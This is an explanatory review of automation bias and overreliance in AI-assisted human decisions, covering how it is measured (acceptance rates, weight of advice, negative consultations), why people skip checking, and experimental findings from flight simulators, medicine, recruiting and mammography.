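# Automation bias and response speed in AI-assisted human decisions

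## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1990s while studying how pilots used computerised aids, and researchers have since looked for it in radiology, drug prescribing and pathology. It is now also a question for ordinary desk work, because large language models, the systems behind chatbots, draft messages to customers and patients for customer service agents and clinicians to approve. The European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, mentions automation bias by name, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

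Suppose a customer asks a support agent at an online shop whether she can still return a coat she bought 20 days ago. Under her message, the agent sees a suggested reply, written by AI, that they can send, edit or ignore. According to the reply, the 14-day return period has passed. Beside it are a send button and a clock that counts the seconds since the case opened. The order record, one click away, shows that the customer bought the coat in a promotion with a 30-day return period.

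An AI-drafted reply can change how fast a customer service agent decides, how good the decision is, and how much thinking goes into it. Time is easy to log, but judging the decision requires knowing the right answer to the customer's question. Thinking is the hardest to observe, so researchers mostly look for checking, which is any effort to test a suggestion against other evidence before accepting it. Speed, quality and checking don't necessarily rise or fall together. An agent who knows the terms of a promotion by heart can correct the draft in five seconds, while a colleague may spend four minutes improving its tone and leave the wrong return period in place. An agent who sends every draft unread does no checking, but the replies are still as accurate as the drafts.

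### The terms and where they came from

Kathleen Mosier, at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, investigated whether aids meant to reduce human error also caused new errors. They had reason to think so because most pilots in Mosier's early simulator work had followed a faulty checklist and shut down the wrong engine. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on a later part of the programme, Skitka distinguished two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong suggestion, either without verifying it or despite contrary signs. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

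Telling the customer that her 14 days are up would be a commission error. Suppose she had also written that the shop charged her card twice. An agent who corrects the return period but misses the double charge because the draft did not mention it makes an omission error.

A related idea, complacency, describes people who supervise an automatic system and notice its failures less often than they would if they did the task by hand. Researchers mostly treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects until *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the studies of both and proposed a single model, in which both result from too much trust in the system. According to that review, complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do for an agent with three chats open. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found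 automation bias even when people had only one task, such as reading electrocardiograms.

Most recent work on AI uses the term "reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates overreliance from trust because reliance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude, and because people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A customer service agent may say in a survey that she distrusts AI-drafted replies but still send them all because the queue is long. Automation bias is one of several explanations for overreliance. Someone who carefully checks a wrong suggestion and still accepts it has overrelied, but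 has not let the machine replace the search for evidence.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the machine without consulting evidence that would have contradicted it. In the strong form, they attend to that evidence and follow the machine anyway. The agent who never opens the order record shows the weak form, while one who opens it, reads "30 days" and still sends the refusal shows the strong form. Both forms require that someone with the expertise of the role could have recognised the contradiction with reasonable effort. This excludes errors that people make under an unreasonable workload. If the record takes a minute and a half to load and the employer allows thirty seconds per case, the agent's mistake may not count as automation bias.

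That exclusion makes sense for deciding whom to blame, but it is awkward for counting errors. The customer gets the same wrong answer whether or not the workload was reasonable, and an outside observer can rarely tell when it became unreasonable. Experiments on time pressure generally count the error regardless of who is to blame.

Another objection to the strong form is that people who follow the machine against their own assessment may have little confidence in that assessment, and deferring looks rational if the machine is usually right. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is well placed when it matches what the system can do, however confident the person feels. In their example, a loan officer accepts a high-risk label for an applicant with irregular earnings, although he knows that the system's data contain too few people with such earnings. The example is persuasive because the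 officer knows about that weakness. Without such knowledge, deferring to a reliable machine can be a sound policy that occasionally produces a wrong answer, so a single wrong answer does not show whether the person was biased or following such a policy.

### Acceptance rates and wrong advice

A company that supplies its agents with drafts can easily compute an acceptance rate, the share of drafts that they send unchanged. Suppose that two agents, Ana and Ben, each receive 100 drafts, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Ana sends the 90 right drafts and rewrites the 10 wrong ones. Ben sends 81 of the right drafts and 9 of the wrong ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 90%, but Ana made no mistakes, while Ben accepted the same share of wrong drafts as of right ones. Perfect judgement would produce a 90% rate on these drafts, and an agent who accepted only 60% would be rejecting at least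 30 right ones.

The rate of agreement with wrong advice is a more informative measure because it excludes the correct drafts. Ana accepted 0 of 10 wrong drafts, and Ben accepted 9 of 10. The corresponding measure of under-reliance is the share of correct advice that a person rejects, which is 0 of 90 for Ana and 9 of 90 for Ben. Both measures require knowing which drafts were wrong, so experimenters often plant the errors themselves.

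Ibrahim and colleagues note that agreement with an AI's advice does not separate people who relied on the AI from people who would have reached the same answer alone. This is true even when the advice is wrong. To tell the two groups apart, a researcher needs to know what each person thought before seeing the advice. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave one answer before seeing the advice and a final answer afterward.

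Imagine that an agent handles 100 cases this way, deciding in each whether the shop owes a refund, yes or no:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 60 | agreement from the start |
| wrong | right | right | 15 | advice corrects a mistake |
| wrong | right | wrong | 5 | under-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | 8 | wrong advice resisted |
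| right | wrong | wrong | 4 | negative consultation |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 8 | shared mistake |

The advice was wrong in 20 cases, and the agent's final answer matched it in 12 of them, so agreement with wrong advice is 60%. In 8 of those 12, the agent had made the same mistake before seeing any advice. The other 4 are negative consultations, in which a person changes a correct first judgement to a wrong one after advice. Raees and Papangelis show that an older way of scoring counts the 8 shared mistakes as overreliance, whereas a scheme that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 excludes them because the person never had to choose between a right answer and a wrong one.

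The error rate also depends on the denominator. A negative consultation is possible only when the agent's first answer is right and the advice is wrong. The four negative consultations are 4% of all cases, but a third of the 12 cases that meet those conditions. The agent's correct answers still rose from 72 before the advice to 83 after it. Advice can therefore raise a person's overall accuracy and still cause errors that the person would not have made alone.

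Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, counted negative consultations among 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's prediction. The researchers scored an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25%, a threshold for DNA sequencing, as the true value. They found 38 negative consultations among the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%. Jovchevski and colleagues, discussing the same experiment, compared those 38 with 29 cases in which an expert gave up a wrong assessment for the AI's correct one. By the 25% criterion, the changes did slightly more harm than good, although the experts' estimates were closer to the true values on average with the AI's help.

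The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, so it understates how often experts gave way when the AI was wrong and they had been right. It may also overstate the AI's influence, because no group repeated the task without AI. Estimates of this kind vary a good deal between observers and probably from week to week, so some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the advice.

Asking for a first answer also changes the situation being studied. Researchers can show the suggestion before the person decides (AI-before) or only after the person has given a first answer (AI-after). Support agents usually work AI-before, since the draft is there when they open the case. A person who has already answered has done some of the thinking that a draft lets people skip, so an AI-after experiment may well underestimate how much a draft would sway the same person at work.

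### Weight of advice

Many judgements are amounts, and people can move part of the way towards a suggestion. For these cases researchers use the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a customer asks when a replacement will arrive. The agent first estimates 10 days, the AI suggests 4, and the agent answers 7. The weight of advice is (7 − 10) / (4 − 10) = 0.5. It would be 0 if the agent had stayed at 10 and 1 if the agent had adopted the AI's 4. It would be about −0.33 if the agent had moved away from the suggestion to 12, and about 1.17 if the agent had overshot it to 3. If the agent's first estimate had also been 4, the denominator would be zero and the measure undefined, so it excludes cases where the agent and the AI agreed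 from the start.

Rosbach and colleagues cite a rough benchmark that moving one's estimate about halfway toward advice is generally reasonable if the advice is well meant and independent of that estimate. In earlier research, people moved only about 30% of the way on average, so by this standard they usually give advice too little weight. The benchmark assumes that the adviser is about as good as the person being advised, and a much better or much worse adviser would deserve a different weight.

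The weight of advice measures how much people relied on a suggestion but not whether they should have, because the formula doesn't include the correct answer. The agent who moved from 10 days to 7 has a weight of advice of 0.5 however long the replacement takes. If it takes 5 days, the move cut the error from 5 days to 2. If it takes 9, the move doubled the error from 1 day to 2.

Researchers often trim values below 0 or above 1 back into that range, which hides people who moved away from the advice or beyond it. Rosbach and colleagues used a different version, which divides the size of the person's move by the sum of that move and the distance still left to the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the person moved towards the advice or away from it. The agent who went from 10 to 12, away from the suggested 4, scores 2 / (2 + 8) = 0.2, the same as a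 colleague who went from 10 to 8.8, towards it.

### Drafted text and response time

These measures fit suggested replies poorly, because a reply can be right about the return period, wrong about the postage and cold in tone, and a worker may accept one part while changing another. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of a draft survives, for instance by edit distance, the amount of change needed to turn the draft into the message sent. This measures adoption well enough, but it can be a very poor measure of whether the worker checked the draft. Suppose the only mistake in a 60-word reply is a "14" that should be "30". An agent who reads the order record and corrects the number has changed one word, while a colleague who rewrites half the reply to sound warmer but keeps the 14 gets a score that suggests far more independence.

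Omission errors leave even less trace, since nobody accepted or rejected anything. To measure them, Skitka had students run a simulated flight display with 100 events that called for a response, six of which the automated aid deliberately did not announce. Failing to respond at all to one of the six counted as an omission error, while any response, even a wrong one, counted as noticing the event. A comparison group faced the same events without the aid, so that the effect of automation could be separated from ordinary inattention. Students with the aid missed more of the six than the comparison group did, but they did better across all 100 events. A customer service team could similarly insert test messages that contain a second problem, such as the double charge, which the draft does not address.

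Response time, like the acceptance rate, does not show how carefully someone checked a draft. Suppose that Ana and Ben both take six seconds per draft. Ana has worked with the return rules for years, so she reads the two facts that matter and compares them with what she knows. Ben reads the first line and presses send. Their logged times would be identical, and because their acceptance rates also match, most of a manager's dashboard would look the same for both. A long time does not show careful checking either, since it may include delays from a slow computer or time spent on the greeting. Average handle time, the usual figure in call centres, also includes the work that follows the contact.

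To tell Ana from Ben, an observer needs evidence of whether each of them checked the AI's answer. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking verification, such as whether people open the sources behind an answer, and using planted errors to compare how often people rely on the AI with how often it is right. Opening the order record is a useful sign, but Ana may not need it when she already knows the rule, and a worker can open a record without reading it. Planted errors are a firmer test. If Ana catches nine out of ten in her six seconds and Ben catches one, they used the time differently.

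## Why people accept a suggestion without checking it

Checking takes time, and when a system is usually right, most checks change nothing. If 95 of every 100 drafted replies are right, an agent who checks each one against the order record gains nothing from 95 of those checks. Some people who accept a suggestion unchecked have therefore made a reasonable calculation. Others are distracted or give too much weight to the first answer they see.

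### The cost of checking

A person gains by checking when

(chance the advice is wrong) × (chance a check catches it) × (loss the person bears) > (seconds needed) × (value of a second)

The left side is the expected loss the person avoids by checking, and the right side is the cost of the check. Suppose 5% of drafts are wrong, opening the order record takes 60 seconds and exposes 80% of the errors, and the agent values a second at 1 cent. The check costs 60 cents and catches an error in 4% of cases (0.05 × 0.8), so it is worth making only if a mistake would cost the agent more than $15. If the AI improves and only 1% of drafts are wrong, the check catches an error in 0.8% of cases, and a mistake would have to cost the agent more than $75.

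An agent ignores the customer's loss in this calculation unless they care about it or expect to answer for it. Suppose wrongly refusing to take back the coat costs the customer $120, the shop $30 in future business, and the agent an average of $2 from occasional reprimands. With 5% of drafts wrong, a check saves the customer $4.80 on average, the shop $1.20 and the agent 8 cents. The customer and the shop would both want the agent to take a minute to check, but the agent does better by sending the draft unchecked. An agent on an hourly wage loses no money by checking, but still has a reason to hurry if other customers are waiting.

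Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, built a mathematical model of this conflict. A worker can do a task by hand, use an AI unchecked, or use the AI and check the result. In their illustrative example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. A success is worth 14 units more than a failure to the worker and 26 units more to the employer, and the employer gives the worker's effort only 30% of the weight the worker does. Suppose the task takes 3 units of effort by hand and the worker is too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worthwhile. By using the AI unchecked, the worker loses 1.4 units from the lower success rate but saves 3 units of effort, a net gain of 1.6. The employer loses 2.6 units from the lower success rate and gains 0.9 from the saved effort, a net loss of 1.7.

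The worker in this model knows exactly how good the AI is and has no bias. The model also has tipping points, because a worker who gains anything by delegating gains most by delegating everything. A small change in the AI, or in the worker's skill at spotting errors, can switch the worker from one way of working to another. If real workers behave like this, checking in a team could collapse after a modest improvement in the drafts. This is a theoretical possibility, and the model cannot be used to estimate how many unchecked replies come from such calculations.

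### How a better machine can let more errors through

Suppose a mistake costs the agent $20. When 5% of the AI's drafts are wrong, checking is worthwhile if a mistake costs more than $15, so the agent checks every draft, catches 80% of the errors and sends 1% of replies with a mistake. When a new version of the AI gets only 2% of drafts wrong, the threshold rises to $37.50 and the agent stops checking. As a result, 2% of replies now contain a mistake, twice as many as before, even though the AI makes fewer errors.

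For every 100 replies sent without checking, the agent saves 100 minutes, worth $60 at a cent a second, and makes one extra mistake, which costs the agent $20. The agent is $40 better off, but if the mistake also costs the customer $120, the two of them together lose $80.

The example depends on the check being all or nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a person who can choose how long to check. Each extra minute adds less to the chance of finding an error, and the person stops when another minute of checking would no longer be expected to save more time than it takes. Because that point depends on how likely it is that an undiscovered error remains, and not on the AI's initial error rate, a more accurate AI saves time in this model and never makes the result worse. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 to fix, and a missed error takes up 600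 minutes of someone's time later. The person should check until the share of drafts with an undiscovered error falls to 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. This takes about 12 minutes per draft if the AI is wrong 10% of the time and about 4 minutes if it is wrong 2% of the time, but 0.85% of drafts go out wrong in both cases. Once the AI's error rate is below 0.85%, the person stops checking, and errors fall as the AI improves.

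That reassuring result holds only if the person knows how often the AI is wrong. Lijo also considers someone who believes the AI errs a tenth as often as it does. If the true error rate is high enough that this person still does some checking, they let through ten times as many errors as a well-informed person. They appear to save about 12 minutes per draft, but the total time, including later repairs, is 33.5 minutes longer. Someone who believes the AI errs ten times as often as it does wastes only about 7 minutes.

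To be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below 0.85%, a person would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. Ben, who sends every draft unread, learns about mistakes only when customers complain. The 0.85% stopping point also assumes that the person cares about the whole loss. If only 60 of the 600 minutes fall on the person who checks, the stopping point rises to 10%, and they never check an AI that is wrong less often than that.

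It is unclear whether people adjust their checking by degrees. In Lijo's experiment, AI reviewers of AI-written financial briefs tended to check either everything or nothing. This resembles the simple example more than the gradual model, but it is weak evidence about people.

People may also become less likely to catch an error as errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on supervising AI in high-stakes fields, notes that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. If an agent's catch rate fell from 80% to 50% when only 1% of drafts were wrong, the $75 threshold would rise to $120. Employers face a similar problem, because the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to *When better AI makes oversight harder*, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. Oversight is cheaper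 when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. For instance, if 30% of drafts about promotional orders are wrong, checking one is worthwhile whenever a mistake would cost the agent more than $2.50.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people put in less effort when their AI is better. The paper's model assumes that a worker can always find the right answer by making an effort, and does so only when the AI leaves enough doubt. A worker who would accept up to a 10% risk of error to avoid the effort investigates a job candidate whom the AI rates as 60% likely to be good, but accepts the AI's verdict on one rated at 95%. A more precise AI leaves fewer candidates in doubt, so the worker investigates less. In the model, combined accuracy is perfect with a useless AI, because the worker investigates everyone, and with a flawless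 AI, but lower when the AI's quality is in between.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They had to decide, on mathematical ability alone, whom to interview for a software engineering job. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua could compare each decision with a test score. The recruiters were paid their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Some worked alone, and others had an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or nearly 100% of the time and were told how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, and the other 32 counted.

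| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| Correct interview decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 10 seconds longer on each application than those without AI, while the 85% AI made almost no difference to time. Effort therefore fell with AI quality only between the two imperfect AIs. The number of clicks recruiters used to open parts of an application barely differed between the groups, so the extra 10 seconds may have gone on comparing the AI's recommendation with information that everyone had opened.

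The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Chance could easily explain the one-point gap in correct decisions between recruiters using the two AIs (p = 0.52). The recruiters with the worse AI did better on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance. The 53% agreement rate is also puzzling, because a recruiter who was right 72% of the time and ignored the 75%-accurate AI would still agree with it in about 61% of cases if the recruiter's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated.

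In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, although he is more optimistic about the results on time and effort. He also points out that the two groups read different descriptions of their AI. One group read that its AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other read that its AI had performed "well" and made "some", so the wording may have mattered more than the percentages. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people work faster when they believe their AI is better, but poor evidence that a better AI makes their decisions worse.

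### Anchoring on the first answer

Someone can check a suggestion and still give it too much weight because of anchoring, the tendency for the first piece of information a person sees to pull their later judgement towards it. In the usual explanation, people adjust that first answer only until it seems plausible. Suppose an agent thinks a replacement could plausibly arrive in 6 to 12 days. Without a suggestion, they might estimate 9. If the draft gives 4, they move up to 6 and stop there because 6 already seems plausible.

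*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes anchoring as giving the AI's answer more weight than its reliability deserves. For example, if an AI is right four times out of five and advises against a refund, its advice favours refusal by 4 to 1. The agent then reads the order record, which favours a refund by 6 to 1. If nothing else favours either answer, the combined evidence favours a refund by 6 to 4. In the paper's model, an anchored person raises the AI's odds to a power greater than one. If the power is two, the AI's 4 to 1 becomes 16 to 1, which outweighs the record's 6 to 1. The agent refuses the refund despite having read the record, which would be the strong form of automation bias.

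Adjusting takes effort, so people may also stop early to save time. Rastogi and colleagues tested this in an online experiment and found that participants were less anchored to the AI's answer when they had more time.

The pathology experts studied by Rosbach and colleagues also moved towards the AI's answers. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate a weight of 0.55. Poor predictions influenced the experts less, but still had an effect. The 0.44 probably overstates the anchoring, because experts judging the same images again without AI would also have tended to move towards an accurate prediction. Experts still moved towards predictions that made their estimates worse, which is clearer evidence of anchoring.

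### Attention elsewhere

People also skip checks because they are busy with something else. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* summarises Parasuraman and Manzey's review, noting that people are especially likely to skip verification under a heavy mental load. An agent with three chats open loses more for each second spent on the order record. If a second is worth 3 cents to them instead of 1, the $15 threshold becomes $45.

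People sometimes choose not to check. In interviews reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who used AI tools said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One scrolled through YouTube while an AI coding tool worked in the background. Another didn't look at much of what the AI was doing unless something stopped working. Waiting for a failure is reasonable with software that crashes when it is wrong, but nothing visibly fails when a polite reply to a customer gives the wrong return period. A third interviewee became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

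Interviews can make inattention sound more deliberate than it was. People notice when they decide not to check a low-stakes answer, but they may not notice when their attention drifts. For example, someone who means to check every draft might stop reading carefully after the fiftieth without ever deciding that checking wasn't worth the effort.

### Losing the option to say "I don't know"

A customer service agent who isn't sure about a return period can offer to find out, but a confident AI draft makes this option easy to forget. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this option with 3,132 participants. Every participant got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.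 Some also had advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers had chosen questions that this model almost always got wrong.

In some groups, participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and received nothing for declining. The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer.

| Study | Advice | Payment for accuracy | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
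|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | on request | no | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | on request | no | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | on request | no | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | on request | yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | on request | no | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | on request | yes, with reminders | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | shown automatically | no | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | shown automatically | yes, with reminders | 39% | 7% |

Access to AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" in every study. The fourth study is closest to customer service, because the advice appeared whether or not participants wanted it. Without payment, participants with AI answered correctly about 9% of the time, compared with about 28% for those without it, so they must have missed some questions they would otherwise have got right. The second study measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without payment, the average was 76 for participants with AI and 30 for those without it.

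Paying participants for accuracy helped somewhat. In the second study, participants with AI asked for its advice on 4.9 of the six questions when they were paid for accuracy, down from 5.4, and their correct answers rose from 10% to 17%. Accuracy improved by similar amounts in the third and fourth studies. But payment did little to restore "I don't know" answers. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining to answer, but they found no sign of this, and the effect was small with or without AI.

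Payment may have had so little effect because participants were too confident to see a need for more care. When rewards and penalties are equal, answering makes sense for anyone who thinks they are more likely right than wrong, and the average confidence of paid participants with AI was 74 out of 100. Yet the second study's figures imply that paid participants lost about 6 cents per question with AI and about 1 cent without it.

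Marcoccia and colleagues argue that, because the AI was nearly always wrong, its users were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. The AI was indeed unreliable in these experiments, but participants didn't know that the questions had been chosen to make it fail. They may have trusted it because other chatbots had usually given them good answers. The experiments also don't show how often people would decline to answer if the AI were usually right, or if a mistake cost much more than 10 cents. The researchers did not record whether participants looked for the answer elsewhere. They relate their results to what Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender", in which people who consult a wrong AI become less accurate and more confident.

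### Misjudging the time saved

To judge whether checking is worthwhile, people need to know how much time they are saving. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, tested whether they do, with 1,237 participants and 24 tasks that took less than five minutes, such as naming an Olympic medallist or summarising an article. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without help. Another group did them, either alone or with a chat window connected to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

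People expected AI to save 68.5 seconds per task on average, but expected a highly intelligent human helper to save only 17. The tasks actually took about as long with AI as without it, and those done with AI took 58 seconds longer than predicted. Predictions for unaided work were accurate on average. AI saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks but no time on the easy ones.

On one logic problem, people expected AI to save them more than two minutes, but those who used it took almost two minutes longer than those who worked alone. GPT-4o tended to give long, abstract answers to this problem, and participants spent far more time working through them than writing their prompts.

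Participants rated the tasks 0.61 points less effortful with AI on a seven-point scale, even though they took no less time overall. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake saving effort for saving time. If so, people may keep choosing AI because the work feels faster, but the researchers have only preliminary evidence for this feedback loop. Their analysis also left out wrong and careless answers, so it cannot show whether people would have saved time by accepting the AI's answers without reading them.

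Suggested replies may produce a smaller illusion, because the agent does not have to write a prompt but still has to read the draft, compare it with the record and decide what to change. For a simple question, typing "Yes, you have 30 days" could be quicker than reviewing a draft. Checking also takes effort as well as time, and a tired agent may find a 60-second check harder than its length implies and skip it even when it would be worth the time.

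### Bias or a sensible saving of effort

Researchers disagree about how much unchecked acceptance counts as a bias. Collins notes that Dell'Acqua's recruiters were right about 74% of the time with an AI that was right 85% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every suggestion. In his view, the recruiters with the better AI relied on it too little, and a company would do better to take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, similarly found that people checking facts online put in less effort when the AI was confident, but still gave its predictions too little weight overall.

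Collins's argument is convincing for the recruiters, who knew little about a candidate's mathematics that could improve on the AI's prediction. It applies less well to the agent with the coat, because the order record contains the 30-day return period and the draft evidently does not take it into account. An agent who reads the record can be right when the AI is wrong, even if the AI is right more often overall.

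If people skip checking as a sensible way to save effort, rather than out of bias, they should check more when mistakes matter more or when they learn that the AI is less reliable. The recruiters who knew that their AI was right only 75% of the time spent longer on each application, and the film participants asked for less advice when they were paid for accuracy. Both results suggest that people have some control over how much they rely on AI. The large effect that remained despite payment could be bias or an honest mistake about how good the AI was.

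Lijo finds the same ambiguity in an experiment by Dell'Acqua and other researchers, who gave management consultants a task chosen to be just beyond the AI's abilities. Consultants with AI finished faster but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. They may have trusted the AI too much, or seen little reason to check carefully when nothing important depended on the answer. Lijo suggests that researchers could tell these explanations apart by varying the stakes or by telling participants how often the AI fails at the task.

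Accepting a suggestion without checking it can be sensible for the worker but bad for the customer. *When Thinking Pays Off*, by Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, identifies existing incentives as a structural cause of overreliance. For example, a support agent may know that one AI-drafted reply in twenty is wrong. If a mistake costs the agent $2 and the customer $120, a warning about automation bias gives the agent no new reason to open the order record.

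## How often professionals follow wrong advice

Experiments on wrong advice have produced very different results. In one, doctors who had already reached the right answer abandoned it about a third of the time when an AI disagreed. In another, inexperienced radiologists misjudged four out of five images when the AI suggested the wrong category. In a large experiment, other radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight. The results differ partly because several of the experiments did not measure how people would have answered without the advice.

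### Students in a flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reported the simulated flight experiment introduced earlier, which tested 80 undergraduates rather than pilots. Each student completed eight flights of just over eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, the student had to press the correct button. For half of the students, an aid announced these events and recommended a response.

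The researchers told the students with the aid that it could make mistakes but that the other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. According to Skitka's report to NASA, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

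On average, these students estimated that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They may not have looked at the gauges, because the joystick task needed constant attention. We therefore can't tell from the error counts whether they went wrong because they trusted the aid or because they were distracted.

Students with the aid still did better overall, getting 89 of the 100 events right compared with 84 for students without it, because the aid failed on only 12 events. On the 88 events that it handled properly, students with the aid responded correctly about 94% of the time, compared with 82% for those without it. On the 12 where it failed, Skitka's totals imply success rates of 47% with the aid and 99% without it. If those rates had stayed the same with a less reliable aid, the advantage would have disappeared once it failed on about 20% of events.

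### Pooled estimates from medicine

In 2012, Goddard and colleagues reviewed studies of clinical decision support, software that advises clinicians on matters such as diagnoses and prescriptions. They estimated that when the software was wrong, clinicians who used it were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than clinicians who did not. This increase is relative, so if clinicians working alone would get 30% of such cases wrong, wrong advice would raise the figure to about 38%.

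The 26% estimate averages over different software and tasks. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found large discrepancies in how researchers reported automation bias, and few studies that tested it statistically against a control condition. Among people with only one task, the bias typically appeared when they were diagnosing rather than monitoring, and when the advice was hard to verify. The estimate is good evidence that wrong advice does harm, but it doesn't reliably predict how much harm to expect in a particular workplace.

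Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree to prescribe for nine simulated patients, with correct computer advice, incorrect advice or none. Correct advice prevented many errors, while incorrect advice led to more errors than no advice, a comparison that many studies lack. In related work on simulated prescribing, fewer participants opened the relevant drug references when the advice was incorrect than when they had no advice, and those who spent less time on the references made more errors. This reduced checking is more direct evidence of automation bias than a count of wrong answers.

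### Mammograms with planted errors

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, found a much larger effect. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and rate each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, which helps doctors decide what to do next, such as whether to do a biopsy. With each image, the radiologists saw a BI-RADS category that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it themselves. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

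The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The group sizes and average experience come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Radiologists | Number | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
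| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | about 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, radiologists with five months of experience were almost as accurate as those with eleven years, a sign that the suggestions helped the beginners. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists did better than the others but still misjudged more than half of the images. Radiologists could also be wrong without copying the suggestion, by choosing a third category. But on a separate measure of bias, inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow suggestions that made an image look more suspicious than it was.

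The fall from 80% to 20% probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because the 80% includes any help from right ones. Nobody in the experiment read the images without suggestions. If inexperienced radiologists would have judged 50% of the images correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points, not 60.

The ten correct opening suggestions probably also enlarged the effect. By a standard rule of probability, someone who knows nothing about a system and sees it succeed ten times in a row should expect it to be right about 92% of the time (11/12). The AI was right on only 70% of the next 40 images. According to Diagnostic Imaging, inexperienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a median of 2. It is sensible for someone with those beliefs to defer to the AI, and the researchers had given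 the radiologists good reason to rate it highly. A real system that worked well for months could build the same trust, but its accuracy would not usually fall so far so suddenly.

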